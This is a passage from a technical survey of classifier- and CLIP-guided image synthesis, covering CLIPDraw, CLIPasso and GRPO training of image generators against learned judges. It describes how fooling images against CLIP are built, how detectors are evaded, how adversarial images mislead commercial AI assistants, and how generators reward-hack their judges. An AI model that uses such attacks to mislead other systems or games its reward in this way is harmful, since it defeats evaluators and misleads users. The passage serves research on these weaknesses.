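*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) kept the classifier but trained it adversarially for every level of noise. The researchers made pairs of pictures with the same label and random starting point, one with ordinary guidance and one with robust guidance. Robust guidance did better on FID and several other measures, and people clearly preferred its pictures. The human result matters more here because it doesn't depend on another network, although it measured preference, not whether people could identify what the pictures showed.

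Later work also suggests that accuracy is a poor way to choose a classifier for this job. *Dual-Solver* (2026) used various classifiers to train the procedure that turns a diffusion model's predictions into a finished picture. More accurate classifiers led to clearly lower precision when the model ran nine times per picture, but there was little relationship between accuracy and precision when it ran three times.

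Researchers now try to make the measurements less dependent on one network. *AdvFD* (2026) reports a distance averaged over six networks, including Inception, CLIP and DINOv2. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) also gives an average over the three networks that it did not use in training, because scores from the networks used in training could be too favorable. By FID alone, generators have improved greatly since 2021, from Dhariwal and Nichol's 4.59 to 1.11 in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026).

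That last system still uses a classifier's score as one of its training goals. Early in the final stage of training, the classification goal raised the Inception Score more, while training against a discriminator alone improved FID faster. Later, adding classification improved both scores.

### Single models that classify and generate

Instead of pairing a classifier with a generative model, one can train a single network to do both jobs. Grathwohl and colleagues trained theirs to maximize

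$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y|x)+\log p(x)$$

The first term is ordinary classification. The second required their network to generate its own comparison images during training. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes this as taking about 20 noisy gradient steps per weight update, starting from a store of earlier images. The procedure is slow and unstable, and *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) notes that the images are worse than those of dedicated generators.

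In 2021, *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* found that adversarial training gives a network low energy around real photographs, and that the energy varies little nearby. Low energy means that the network treats an image as likely. This could explain why changing an image to raise a robust classifier's score makes it more like a photograph. In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and Rohde showed in 2022 that a network trained adversarially to choose between two classes learns which region of image space real images occupy.

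Yin, Zhang and colleagues built a joint model on this basis in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026). The network learns robust classification and also learns to tell real photographs from comparison images created by gradient steps. False positives found by these steps therefore become training examples, much as SPIRAL's drawings did for its discriminator. Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives an FID of 3.29 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier had scored 36.0 seven years earlier, at a slightly smaller image size.

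Others have tried the same combination. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) trains one model on real photographs, adversarial examples and generated images, and tries to give all three similar energies. It reports strong robustness with little loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and parts of ImageNet. *EGC*, a 2023 diffusion model, supplies its own classifier guidance. On CIFAR-10 it reached an FID of 3.30 and an accuracy of 95.9%, which is about as accurate as Grathwohl and colleagues' standard classifier.

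A generative model can also classify images without an extra part. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) used diffusion models trained on labeled images. To classify a picture, the program adds noise to it, has the model predict the noise under each possible label, and picks the label that gives the most accurate predictions. With two classes, it repeats this for 100 samples of noise. These classifiers set records for accuracy on photographs that differ from the training set in misleading ways, such as birds on unusual backgrounds. But *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) found that models that make better pictures don't necessarily classify better.

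For a drawing program, it matters which number such a model supplies as the score. Converting its estimates into a probability for each label gives

$$p(y|x)=\frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x|y')\,p(y')}$$

and the division again compares the classes only with one another, so a scribble can still get a high probability for "meerkat". The undivided $p(x|y)$ would be a better reward, provided the model estimates it well far from its training images, which Glow did not. A model trained only on photographs may also give a low $p(x|y)$ to every line drawing, including the good ones.

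Some evidence suggests that generative classifiers respond to images more like people do than discriminative classifiers do. Reznik and colleagues cite Golan and colleagues' finding that generative and hybrid classifiers predicted people's judgments of ambiguous MNIST and CIFAR-10 images better than discriminative ones. They also cite a 2024 study by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos in which classifiers built from text-to-image models favored shape over texture about as much as people do. Reznik and colleagues did not test any generative classifiers themselves, and they leave open whether the advantage would hold for ImageNet's classes.

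## Drawing with CLIP as the judge (2021–2025)

A user of Akten and Grierson's program could ask for a meerkat, because "meerkat" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but not for a meerkat on a bicycle. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches any short text. Programs that used CLIP to score their drawings soon produced recognizable drawings of a wide range of subjects. But CLIP also gives some meaningless images higher scores than real pictures of the subject, so good drawings depend heavily on how the program searches and what it can draw.

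### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers called an **embedding**, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length, which is 512 numbers in some common versions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$s(x,c)=\frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $f(c)$ is the embedding of text $c$. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

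Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Every training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and scores each image against each text, which makes over a billion scores. Training then raises the scores of the true pairs relative to the rest. The part of the loss that compares texts is

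$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_i,c_j)/\tau}}$$

and a mirror-image formula compares the images for each text. This is softmax again, with the texts in the batch taking the place of the class list. The temperature τ ended up at 0.01, so a lead of 0.1 in the score multiplies a text's share of the probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Radford and colleagues had first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption. Training it to match whole captions to images was about 12 times as efficient, measured by how quickly the network learned to recognize ImageNet's classes.

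To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes each class name as a text and picks the text that scores highest against the photograph. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet this way without training on ImageNet's labeled photographs. A drawing program uses only one text, the prompt, and adjusts the drawing to raise that text's score.

### What the score leaves out

Open-ended text removes the fixed list of classes, but it doesn't add an estimate of *p(x)*, the probability of the image itself. In theory, the score that minimizes CLIP's loss is, apart from its scale and a constant,

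$$\log\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}$$

This measures how much more likely the image is with that text than in general. The image's plausibility cancels out, as it does in a classifier's confidence, so static can in theory score as high as a photograph.

CLIP also learns little about such images from its training data. It is trained to pick which of 32,768 pictures from the web belongs to a caption. None of those pictures was found by searching for high scores, so training doesn't correct false positives the way SPIRAL's discriminator training did.

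### How CLIPDraw makes a drawing

Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, built a drawing program around CLIP that needs no training of its own. It works as follows:

1. CLIP computes the embedding of the prompt.
2. The program scatters Bézier curves at random over a white canvas. Each curve has three to five control points that set its shape, along with a thickness, a color and a degree of transparency.
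3. A differentiable renderer turns the curves into pixels. It can also calculate how each pixel would change if a control point moved slightly or a color shifted.
4. The program makes several copies of the image, then tilts each one as if seen from a different angle and crops it at random.
5. CLIP scores every copy against the prompt, and the program adds up the scores.
6. Gradients run back from the total through CLIP and the renderer to the curves. The program changes every curve a little in the direction that raises the total, then returns to step 3.

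CLIPDraw's main examples use 256 curves, eight copies and 250 rounds, and a drawing usually takes less than a minute on an ordinary graphics processor. The program adjusts the whole drawing at every step but keeps the number of curves fixed. Akten and Grierson's program added one short line at a time and never changed it afterward.

### What the strokes and the random views prevent

Frans and colleagues compared CLIPDraw with versions that lacked one of its parts, and only the full version, which combined curves with random crops and tilts, produced recognizable drawings. Without the crops and tilts, the drawings got high scores but looked like nonsense to people. The version that kept the crops and tilts but used independent pixels instead of curves made interesting textures but didn't arrange colors and shapes into a picture.

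The curves and the random views block different kinds of false positive. A curve changes many neighboring pixels together, so the program can't easily build the fine patterns that a pixel search exploits. The random views penalize arrangements that score well only from one exact position, because the program tests eight copies of the drawing in each of 250 rounds, for a total of 2,000 slightly different views.

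Changing the view isn't enough by itself. Nguyen and colleagues' CPPN images kept their high scores when cropped or mirrored, perhaps because a crop of a repeated pattern contains much the same pattern.

Frans and colleagues also tried searching BigGAN's inputs. The results were detailed, but the method failed on prompts for things BigGAN can't make. Curves are a weaker image prior. They rule out much of the static but allow cartoons, diagrams and imaginary scenes.

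Using fewer curves tightens this prior. With 16 curves, the drawing for "The Eiffel Tower" was a tower of a few straight lines. Its square base and scaffolding began to appear with 32 and 64 curves, and drawings with more curves also had shading and a background.

The evidence for all of this is a page of pictures. Frans and colleagues say they chose most of the paper's examples to illustrate particular behaviors, but did not choose the ones in this comparison that way. They report no scores for the different versions and did not ask people to identify the drawings. Readers can easily see the difference between a drawing and nonsense, but they can't tell from this comparison how often CLIPDraw succeeds.

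Akten and Grierson's meerkat was still a scribble even though it was also made of strokes. CLIPDraw failed in the same way without random views, so their absence may be part of the explanation. But CLIPDraw also differs from Akten and Grierson's program in having color, thick and thin lines, and a search that follows gradients.

CLIP may also be a better critic for drawings than Inception-v3, because it was trained on captioned images from the web, which include cartoons, paintings and logos. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 networks, including CLIP and Inception-v3, on sketches people had made in 4 to 32 seconds. CLIP was among the most accurate, and its answers were among the closest to people's. The researchers gave each network an extra layer trained on sketches, so the test measured how useful the network's features are, not how well its original score works. All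 17 networks matched people's answers much less closely than other people did.

### Drawings that contain the words of the prompt

CLIPDraw sometimes writes words from the prompt into the picture. Its drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in one corner, and the one for "Third Eye" has letters resembling both words scattered across it. The drawing for "Hashtag" repeats the word many times.

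CLIP learned to read text during training, because many images on the web show words that also appear in their captions (*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, 2023). A picture of the word "yeti" therefore legitimately matches the caption "yeti" by the standard of CLIP's training data. Drawing the word is still reward hacking if the user wanted a picture of the animal, and models later trained to write SVG drawings have also drawn words in place of the things requested.

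The program can also satisfy several meanings of a prompt at once. For "Fast Food", it drew hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two joggers in a race. For "a painting of a starry night sky", it drew a sky along with a painter and a canvas. The score doesn't penalize extra objects that bring the drawing's embedding closer to the prompt's.

Frans and colleagues tried to discourage unwanted content with negative prompts, which lower a drawing's total score when it matches them. Penalizing "Words and text" at 0.3 times the weight of the main prompt gave a "Hashtag" drawing with fewer words and more faces. But many of these prompts had almost no effect, and the researchers found no negative prompt, such as "a low-quality drawing", that consistently improved the results. They caution that an image can match the prompt very closely by CLIP's measure and still look messy and ugly to a person.

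*CLIPDraw++* (2023) changed the drawing procedure instead. Its method starts with nearly transparent strokes and randomly leaves some out during the search. This gave cleaner sketches in the paper's own comparison.

### CLIPasso and sketches of a photograph

Vinker, Pajouheshgar and colleagues (2022), in *CLIPasso*, used CLIP to turn a photograph into a line drawing. The program has a fixed number of black curves, all equally thick, and moves only their control points. It doesn't use a text. It compares the sketch with the photograph inside CLIP's image network and minimizes

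$$\sum_{l}\big\|g_l(\text{photo})-g_l(\text{sketch})\big\|_2^2+0.1\,\big(1-s(\text{photo},\text{sketch})\big)$$

The second term uses the final embeddings, which mostly reflect what the picture shows and largely ignore pose and layout. The first term compares the activity $g_l$ at two earlier stages of the network, which retain more information about where things are, so it keeps the sketch close to the shape of the object in the photograph.

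Feather and colleagues' metamers likewise resembled the photograph when matched to it at an early stage of a network. CLIPasso also uses CLIPDraw's random views. Vinker and colleagues say these prevent sketches that score well but mean nothing to people.

The starting positions also matter. The program places the first curves where CLIP's attention overlaps with edges in the photograph. With random positions, it put too many strokes on a woman's hair and too few on her eyes, nose and mouth. It typically makes three sketches, taking about 2,000 steps for each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

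Mukherjee and colleagues, including two of CLIPasso's creators, asked people to identify sketches made by CLIPasso. The program sketched each of 2,048 photographs, from 128 categories, with 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes, for a total of 8,192 sketches. The 1,481 participants typed what they thought the sketches showed, choosing from 1,854 permitted labels. The sketches were about as recognizable as human sketches of the same objects made in 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds.

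People's sketches are a low standard for comparison, though. The correct label made up 3.1% of answers for 4-second sketches and 19.9% for 32-second ones. Random guessing among the 1,854 labels would be right about 0.05% of the time, and many of the wrong answers were close in meaning, so the sketches did convey something. Matching stroke counts to drawing times is also somewhat arbitrary.

CLIPasso's most detailed sketches got much the same range of answers as people's. Its sparse sketches got a different range from people's sparse sketches, even where the two were about equally recognizable. People and the program evidently keep different features when they have only a few strokes. *Conditional Human Sketch Synthesis with Explicit Abstraction Control* (2023) used a version of CLIP that had not guided the drawing to match CLIPasso's sketches of shoes to their photographs, and also found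 that matching became much harder when the sketches had fewer strokes.

CLIPasso needs a photograph, but an image generator can supply one. *SketchFlow* (2026) compared its own sketches with those from a two-stage method, in which the generator SDXL makes a picture from the prompt and CLIPasso traces it. The two-stage sketches often had more convincing depth but could lose the simple cues that make an object recognizable.

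### One meaningless image for ten famous paintings

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger, Kun and colleagues looked for a single image that CLIP would match with many unrelated texts. Their first targets were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa*, *The Scream* and *Guernica*.

CLIP matched each real painting to its own title, with scores between 0.27 and 0.33, and scored it no higher than 0.20 with any other title. The researchers then made one image that looks like noise and scores 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. This image would come first if a user searched a collection for any of these paintings by CLIP score.

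To find it, they minimized

$$L(x)=-\min_{k}\,s(x,c_k)$$

where $c_1$ to $c_{10}$ are the ten titles. Only the title with the lowest score counts at each step. An average would be easier to satisfy with a lopsided result, since an image that scored 0.9 with one title and 0.2 with the other nine would average 0.27. The search raises the lowest score until another title takes its place at the bottom, so all ten rise together.

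Freiberger and colleagues searched in three ways:

- **Gradient search from noise** changes the pixels of a random image for 1,000 steps. This produced the scores of 0.54 and 0.55.
- **Gradient search from an existing picture** keeps every color value within 15 levels (out of 255) of the original. The result still looks like a picture, with some visible artifacts, and scored 0.45 to 0.49.
- **Evolutionary search** uses only CLIP's scores, so it works without access to the network's weights. It varies the 7,056 numbers that go into Stable Diffusion's image decoder. After 18,000 rounds, its unrecognizable image scored 0.32 to 0.38.

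The decoder had learned to reproduce ordinary pictures, but it could still produce other kinds of images when the search fed it arbitrary numbers. Nguyen and colleagues' generator had worked better as an image prior when they kept its inputs within the range typical of photographs.

Unlike a classifier with a fixed list, CLIP lets a user add the text "Random noise image" as an alternative, but adding such a description doesn't protect CLIP against a search. Ordinary random noise scored 0.28 with that text and at most 0.18 with any of the titles, so CLIP does recognize ordinary noise. But the noise-like image from the gradient search scored only 0.24 with the text, less than half its score with *The Scream*.

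### The gap between images and texts

Even a perfectly suitable caption usually scores only about 0.3, and Freiberger and colleagues think this is why CLIP is vulnerable. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate regions, a separation called the **modality gap**. They scaled the embeddings of 5,000 captioned photographs to length 1 and computed the center of each group. The centers were 0.82 apart, compared with 1.41 for two embeddings at right angles.

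Liang and colleagues trace the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings to the state of the networks before training. An untrained network gives almost the same embedding to everything, so its outputs fill a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two images' embeddings was 0.99. CLIP's two networks start with different random weights and therefore different cones, and training keeps the cones apart.

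CLIP's training loss does little to close the gap. Suppose an image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the other 32,767 captions in the batch. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax already gives the correct caption 99.99% of the probability, so raising its score to 0.90 would hardly reduce the loss.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the difference in starting cones and several other suspected causes, but a gap remained after training. It concludes that the training method produces the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further explanations, including too little training and captions that omit much of what the image shows. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) was still examining the question.

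Whatever its cause, the gap between image and text embeddings leaves room for images that score higher than any photograph. Photographs' embeddings stay in their own region. Freiberger and colleagues hypothesize that the embeddings of unnatural images don't have to stay there, and that a search can therefore move them much closer to the text embeddings.

The narrowness of the text cone helps explain how one image can match ten titles. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between the embeddings of different captions. If *n* embeddings all have a cosine of *r* with one another, an embedding in the middle of them has a cosine with each of

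$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}}$$

For ten captions and an *r* of 0.51, the maximum is 0.75, and for 1,000 captions it is still 0.71. The artwork titles may be more or less alike than the captions Liang and colleagues used, but a score of 0.54 with all ten is well below the limit of 0.75. Covering more texts should also make the search only slightly harder.

Freiberger and colleagues found similar results with ImageNet. They made images that each targeted 25 randomly chosen classes, and compared them with the 50 validation photographs of each class. The image from the gradient search outscored 99.92% of these photographs, all but one of the 1,250. It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs from the 975 classes it did not target. When they targeted half of the terms for kinds of dog, vegetable, motor vehicle or musical instrument, the resulting image scored nearly as high with the other half.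 Images that targeted all 1,000 classes still scored as high as or higher than most real photographs.

### Attempts to repair CLIP

If the gap makes CLIP vulnerable, narrowing it should make CLIP harder to fool. Freiberger and colleagues shifted all the image embeddings toward the text embeddings by a quarter of the distance between the two centers, and shifted the text embeddings toward the image embeddings by the same amount. They chose this distance to preserve CLIP's accuracy. The table gives the share of photographs from the 25 targeted classes that scored lower than the fooling image.

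| Search method | Original CLIP | Shifted CLIP, old image | Shifted CLIP, new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from noise | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Gradient search from a picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The shift almost completely defeats the old images, but that is a weak test because the search had tuned them to a different scoring rule. The images in the last column come from a new search against the shifted model, and the best of them still outscored most photographs. So the gap seems to account for part of the problem, and a drawing program would still face the rest because it runs a new search for every drawing.

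*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that earlier experiments found narrowing the gap after training can also make CLIP worse at other tasks. Liang and colleagues improved some results by widening it, and they doubt that having no gap is desirable.

Freiberger and colleagues also retrained CLIP to match noise and fooling images with a special label. They kept adapting the fooling image to the network as it changed during training. The retrained model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image, but a new search produced an image that scored about as high as real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues' repeated retraining on MNIST had failed in the same way.

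A separate network was 99.01% accurate at detecting the fooling images made from existing pictures. It had trained on 60,000 images, half of them made by the same method as the fooling images in the test. The test did not include images made to fool both CLIP and the detector. Borji got past a detector that had caught everything by making images that fooled the classifier and the detector together.

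In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made fooling images that score even higher and look clearer. Their search raises the average score over the ten titles, penalizes differences between the titles' scores, and keeps pixel values within set limits. Starting from a picture of sunflowers, it reached an average of about 0.65. Removing the color from such an image sharply lowers its score, and a check based on this drop detected altered images with 91% accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that an image could evade the check only with a lower score.

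The weakness extends beyond CLIP. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that also match images with texts, scored a single fooling image higher than typical ImageNet photographs. SigLIP scores each pair separately instead of using softmax, so softmax can't be the only cause. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that small image changes computed on public CLIP models also mislead commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2.

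Freiberger and colleagues' search scored only the full, unaltered image. Scoring random views might have kept it from producing the images it did. Blurring almost any part of one of these images lowered its score by 0.1 to 0.2, while the real paintings' scores changed less, and the researchers describe the images as sensitive to cropping. But CLIPDraw's pixel version used random views and still made only textures, so random views alone would probably not have led to a painting.

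### Natural-looking images from CLIP alone

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got coherent pictures from a pixel search guided only by CLIP. They stored the picture as a stack of layers, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and let the search change all the layers at once. The program enlarges every layer to full size and adds them up:

$$I=\frac12+\frac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

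$P_r$ is the layer with *r* by *r* pixels, and the tanh function keeps brightness within the valid range. Each of the 100 steps scores 32 versions of the picture, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction and added noise. The published pictures include erupting volcanoes, Cambridge on a winter night and imperfect but recognizable national flags.

The layers change the direction of the search, though the program can still make static because the largest layer alone can hold any image. The gradient for the single-pixel layer is the sum of the gradients for all 50,176 pixels in the picture. If those gradients all point toward brightening, the sum is 50,176 times as large as one pixel's gradient, but if they point up or down at random, most of them cancel and the sum is only about 224 times as large. The same happens over smaller areas in the other layers. Changes shared by many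 neighboring pixels therefore grow much faster than fine static, and the picture can reach a high score through broad shapes and colors before the static has built up.

This account follows from the arithmetic of the method, but Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why it works. In their example, an ordinary pixel search produced noise. Adding random views and averaging over three CLIP models gave the image some structure, and adding the layers produced a coherent picture. They report that the method needs both the layers and the random views, but can work with a single CLIP model.

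Fort and Whitaker also measured how much fine detail the pictures contain. In natural images, a pattern that repeats twice as finely is about a quarter as strong, whereas static is equally strong at every scale. Their pictures show the same falloff as natural images. This is not fully independent evidence, because the layers favor coarse patterns from the start.

Like CLIPDraw, the method tends to write the words of the prompt in the image. Fort and Whitaker suppressed this by using "Optical Character Recognition" as a negative prompt. They also found that quality varies between runs and that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. They show examples, but don't test whether people recognize them or report a measure such as FID.

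Fort and Whitaker conclude that discriminative models contain "powerful generative capabilities" and that the division between discriminative and generative models may be partly artificial. The pictures do show that a discriminative model can be the source of a recognizable image. CLIP must contain a lot of information about what a volcano looks like, because nothing else in the program does. Santurkar and colleagues had shown something similar for adversarially trained classifiers, but CLIP was not trained that way.

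But CLIP still doesn't estimate how likely an image is or sample images by their likelihood. Optimizing the pixels directly, instead of the layers, for the same score produces noise rather than a volcano, and Fort and Whitaker note that the noise can match the target almost perfectly. Their method finds good images among the high-scoring ones but doesn't make the score better at distinguishing good images from bad ones, so a different search could still find meaningless images that score well.

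### Replacing CLIP with a diffusion model

A program can take its guidance from a model that learned what whole images look like, instead of relying on the search to keep the picture plausible. *VectorFusion* (2022) did this for vector drawings with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It uses **score distillation**, a technique that *DreamFusion* introduced the same year for making three-dimensional objects.

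The program begins like CLIPDraw. It renders the curves, then tilts and crops the image at random. Next it converts the image into the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with and adds random noise. Stable Diffusion receives the noisy version and the prompt and estimates which part is noise. The difference between this estimate and the noise that the program actually added tells it how to change the curves:

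$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big(\hat\epsilon(z_t,y)-\epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

Here θ is the curves, *z* is the compressed drawing, $z_t$ is its noisy version, *y* is the prompt, ε is the added noise and $\hat\epsilon$ is the estimate of that noise. The weight $w(t)$ depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the program added 0.5 to one value and Stable Diffusion estimates 0.8. The extra 0.3 is part of the drawing, but the model's estimate counts it as noise that doesn't belong in a picture matching the prompt. The program therefore moves the curves to lower that value.

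A texture that raises CLIP's score without forming an object may get no support from a diffusion model, which has to account for the entire picture. The model's estimate still comes from a neural network and may be unreliable for drawings unlike its training data. *VectorFusion* reports better quality than CLIP-guided methods.

For line drawings, the program starts with 16 black curves in random positions, and the prompt includes the phrase "minimal 2d line drawing". If the prompt doesn't specify a simple style, Stable Diffusion tends to favor photographic detail that a few curves can't reproduce. DiffSketcher (2023) applies a version of score distillation to sketches and uses the diffusion model's attention maps to place the first strokes.

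Score distillation tends to produce oversaturated colors, so *VectorFusion* adds a penalty on extreme pixel values when it makes pixel art. Many shapes also shrink or fade until they contribute nothing. The program regularly removes these and adds new circles in random places. It also penalizes curves that cross themselves.

The method also gives a direction for improvement but no score, so it can't be used directly to choose the best of several finished drawings. In a simpler procedure that *VectorFusion* uses for comparison, a diffusion model generates four pictures, CLIP picks the one that best fits the prompt, and the program traces it with curves. CLIP can still be fooled, but the risk is lower there because it only chooses among four existing pictures.

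Comparisons between the two approaches depend partly on the measure. *CLIPDraw++* describes VectorFusion's results as less coherent than its own and supports this with CLIP scores. But its method searches for drawings that CLIP scores highly, so this measure favors them.

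## Training drawing models on the verdicts of learned judges (2023–2026)

CLIPDraw searches from scratch for every drawing. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used a critic's scores to train an image generator, which can then make high-scoring pictures for any prompt without a search. The critic is usually a learned judge, a network trained to predict which pictures people like or whether a picture matches its prompt. If the judge overrates a certain kind of picture, training can teach the generator to make that kind for everyone who uses it.

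### How scores change a generator

A common method is group relative policy optimization, or **GRPO**, which began as a way to train language models. One round has four steps:

1. The generator makes several pictures for the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each one.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score. The result is the picture's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the generator's weights so that pictures with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

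Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, write the advantage of picture *i* in a group of *G* as

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

where $R_i$ is its score. The generator's weights then change so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(r_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(r_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{start}})$$

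Here $r_i$ is how likely the generator is to make the picture now, divided by how likely it was when it made the picture. The clip function keeps that ratio within ε of 1.

Suppose four drawings of a meerkat score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is 0.4, so the advantages are −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.4, and training makes the fourth drawing more likely. If ε is 0.4, the formula stops rewarding further increases once that drawing is 1.4 times as likely as before. This limits how much one lucky score can change the generator. If all four drawings had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from them.

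The last term is the **KL penalty**, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the trained generator has moved from the one that training started with:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{start}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{start}}(x)}\Big]$$

Suppose the trained generator always made one particular drawing, which the original would make once in a million tries. The divergence would be about 13.8. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be 1.38 points of reward, so the change would be worthwhile only if the drawing scored at least that much more than the unchanged generator would get.

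If training could find the best possible generator under this penalty, each picture would have a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{start}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as classifier guidance, with the original generator as the image prior and the judge in place of the classifier. With β at 0.1, if one picture scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 150. But a patch of static that the original generator would practically never make stays very unlikely, even if the judge gives it a perfect score.

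Even without a KL penalty, training favors images that look like pictures, because the generator learns only from its own output, and a generator pretrained on photographs or drawings rarely produces static. The judge's errors that affect training therefore involve pictures close to the generator's usual ones, such as a horse with an extra leg or a landscape in garish colors. These small errors can still add up over thousands of updates, and the KL penalty is meant to limit that.

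GRPO uses only the judge's scores. Other methods send gradients from the judge into the generator, much as CLIPDraw sends them to its curves. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) review both kinds in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. DRaFT, a gradient method from 2023, sometimes lost variety and produced visual patterns peculiar to the judge it was trained on. Another team suspected that access to gradients makes reward hacking easier and therefore used only scores, but reward hacking has also occurred with score-only methods.

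### Distorted objects under four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, with four different rewards for about 3,000 steps each:

- **HPS** is a version of CLIP trained further on people's preferences among pictures.
- **Grounding DINO** is an object detector, which checks whether the things named in the prompt are there.
- **ORM** is a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
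- The fourth reward combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training with HPS raised appeal scores, but the pictures matched their prompts less well and their colors became unnaturally strong. Scores with HPS began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes built around a single object, with lower appeal scores. Combining two rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colors were still too strong.

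Under all four rewards, the generator made objects with the wrong structure. The published examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. A person would still give most of these pictures a sensible label, unlike the scribbles that Inception-v3 labeled "meerkat". A detector can find a tennis racket in a picture even when no real racket could have that shape.

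To test whether judges detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but people had marked one as free of visible faults and the other as faulty. The table shows how often each judge scored the better picture higher. The last column counts a tie as half right, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
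|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Hong and colleagues' own detector | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Judges with similar percentages had different problems. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, but it was right in 46 of the other 59. Its ties don't push the generator toward either a proper racket or a bent one. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA gave the faulty picture the higher score in well over half of the pairs, so a generator trained on them may be pushed toward such faults. HPS was about as accurate as guessing.

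### Adding a detector for the faults

The detector in the last row is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, with a carefully worded instruction. The program asks it whether a picture contains unrealistic faults and uses the probability of "no" as the reward:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The instruction began as a single short question. A language model then suggested new wordings based on examples the detector had got wrong, and the program kept those that worked best on about 200 labeled pictures. The final version lists faults to look for, such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and tells the detector to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The other judges had no such preparation for these faults, which may explain part of the detector's lead.

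Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with the detector's score added to each reward. GPT-4o rated the realism of the resulting pictures on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives these ratings for two sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Reward | 1B model | 1B, with detector | 7B model | 7B, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
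| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
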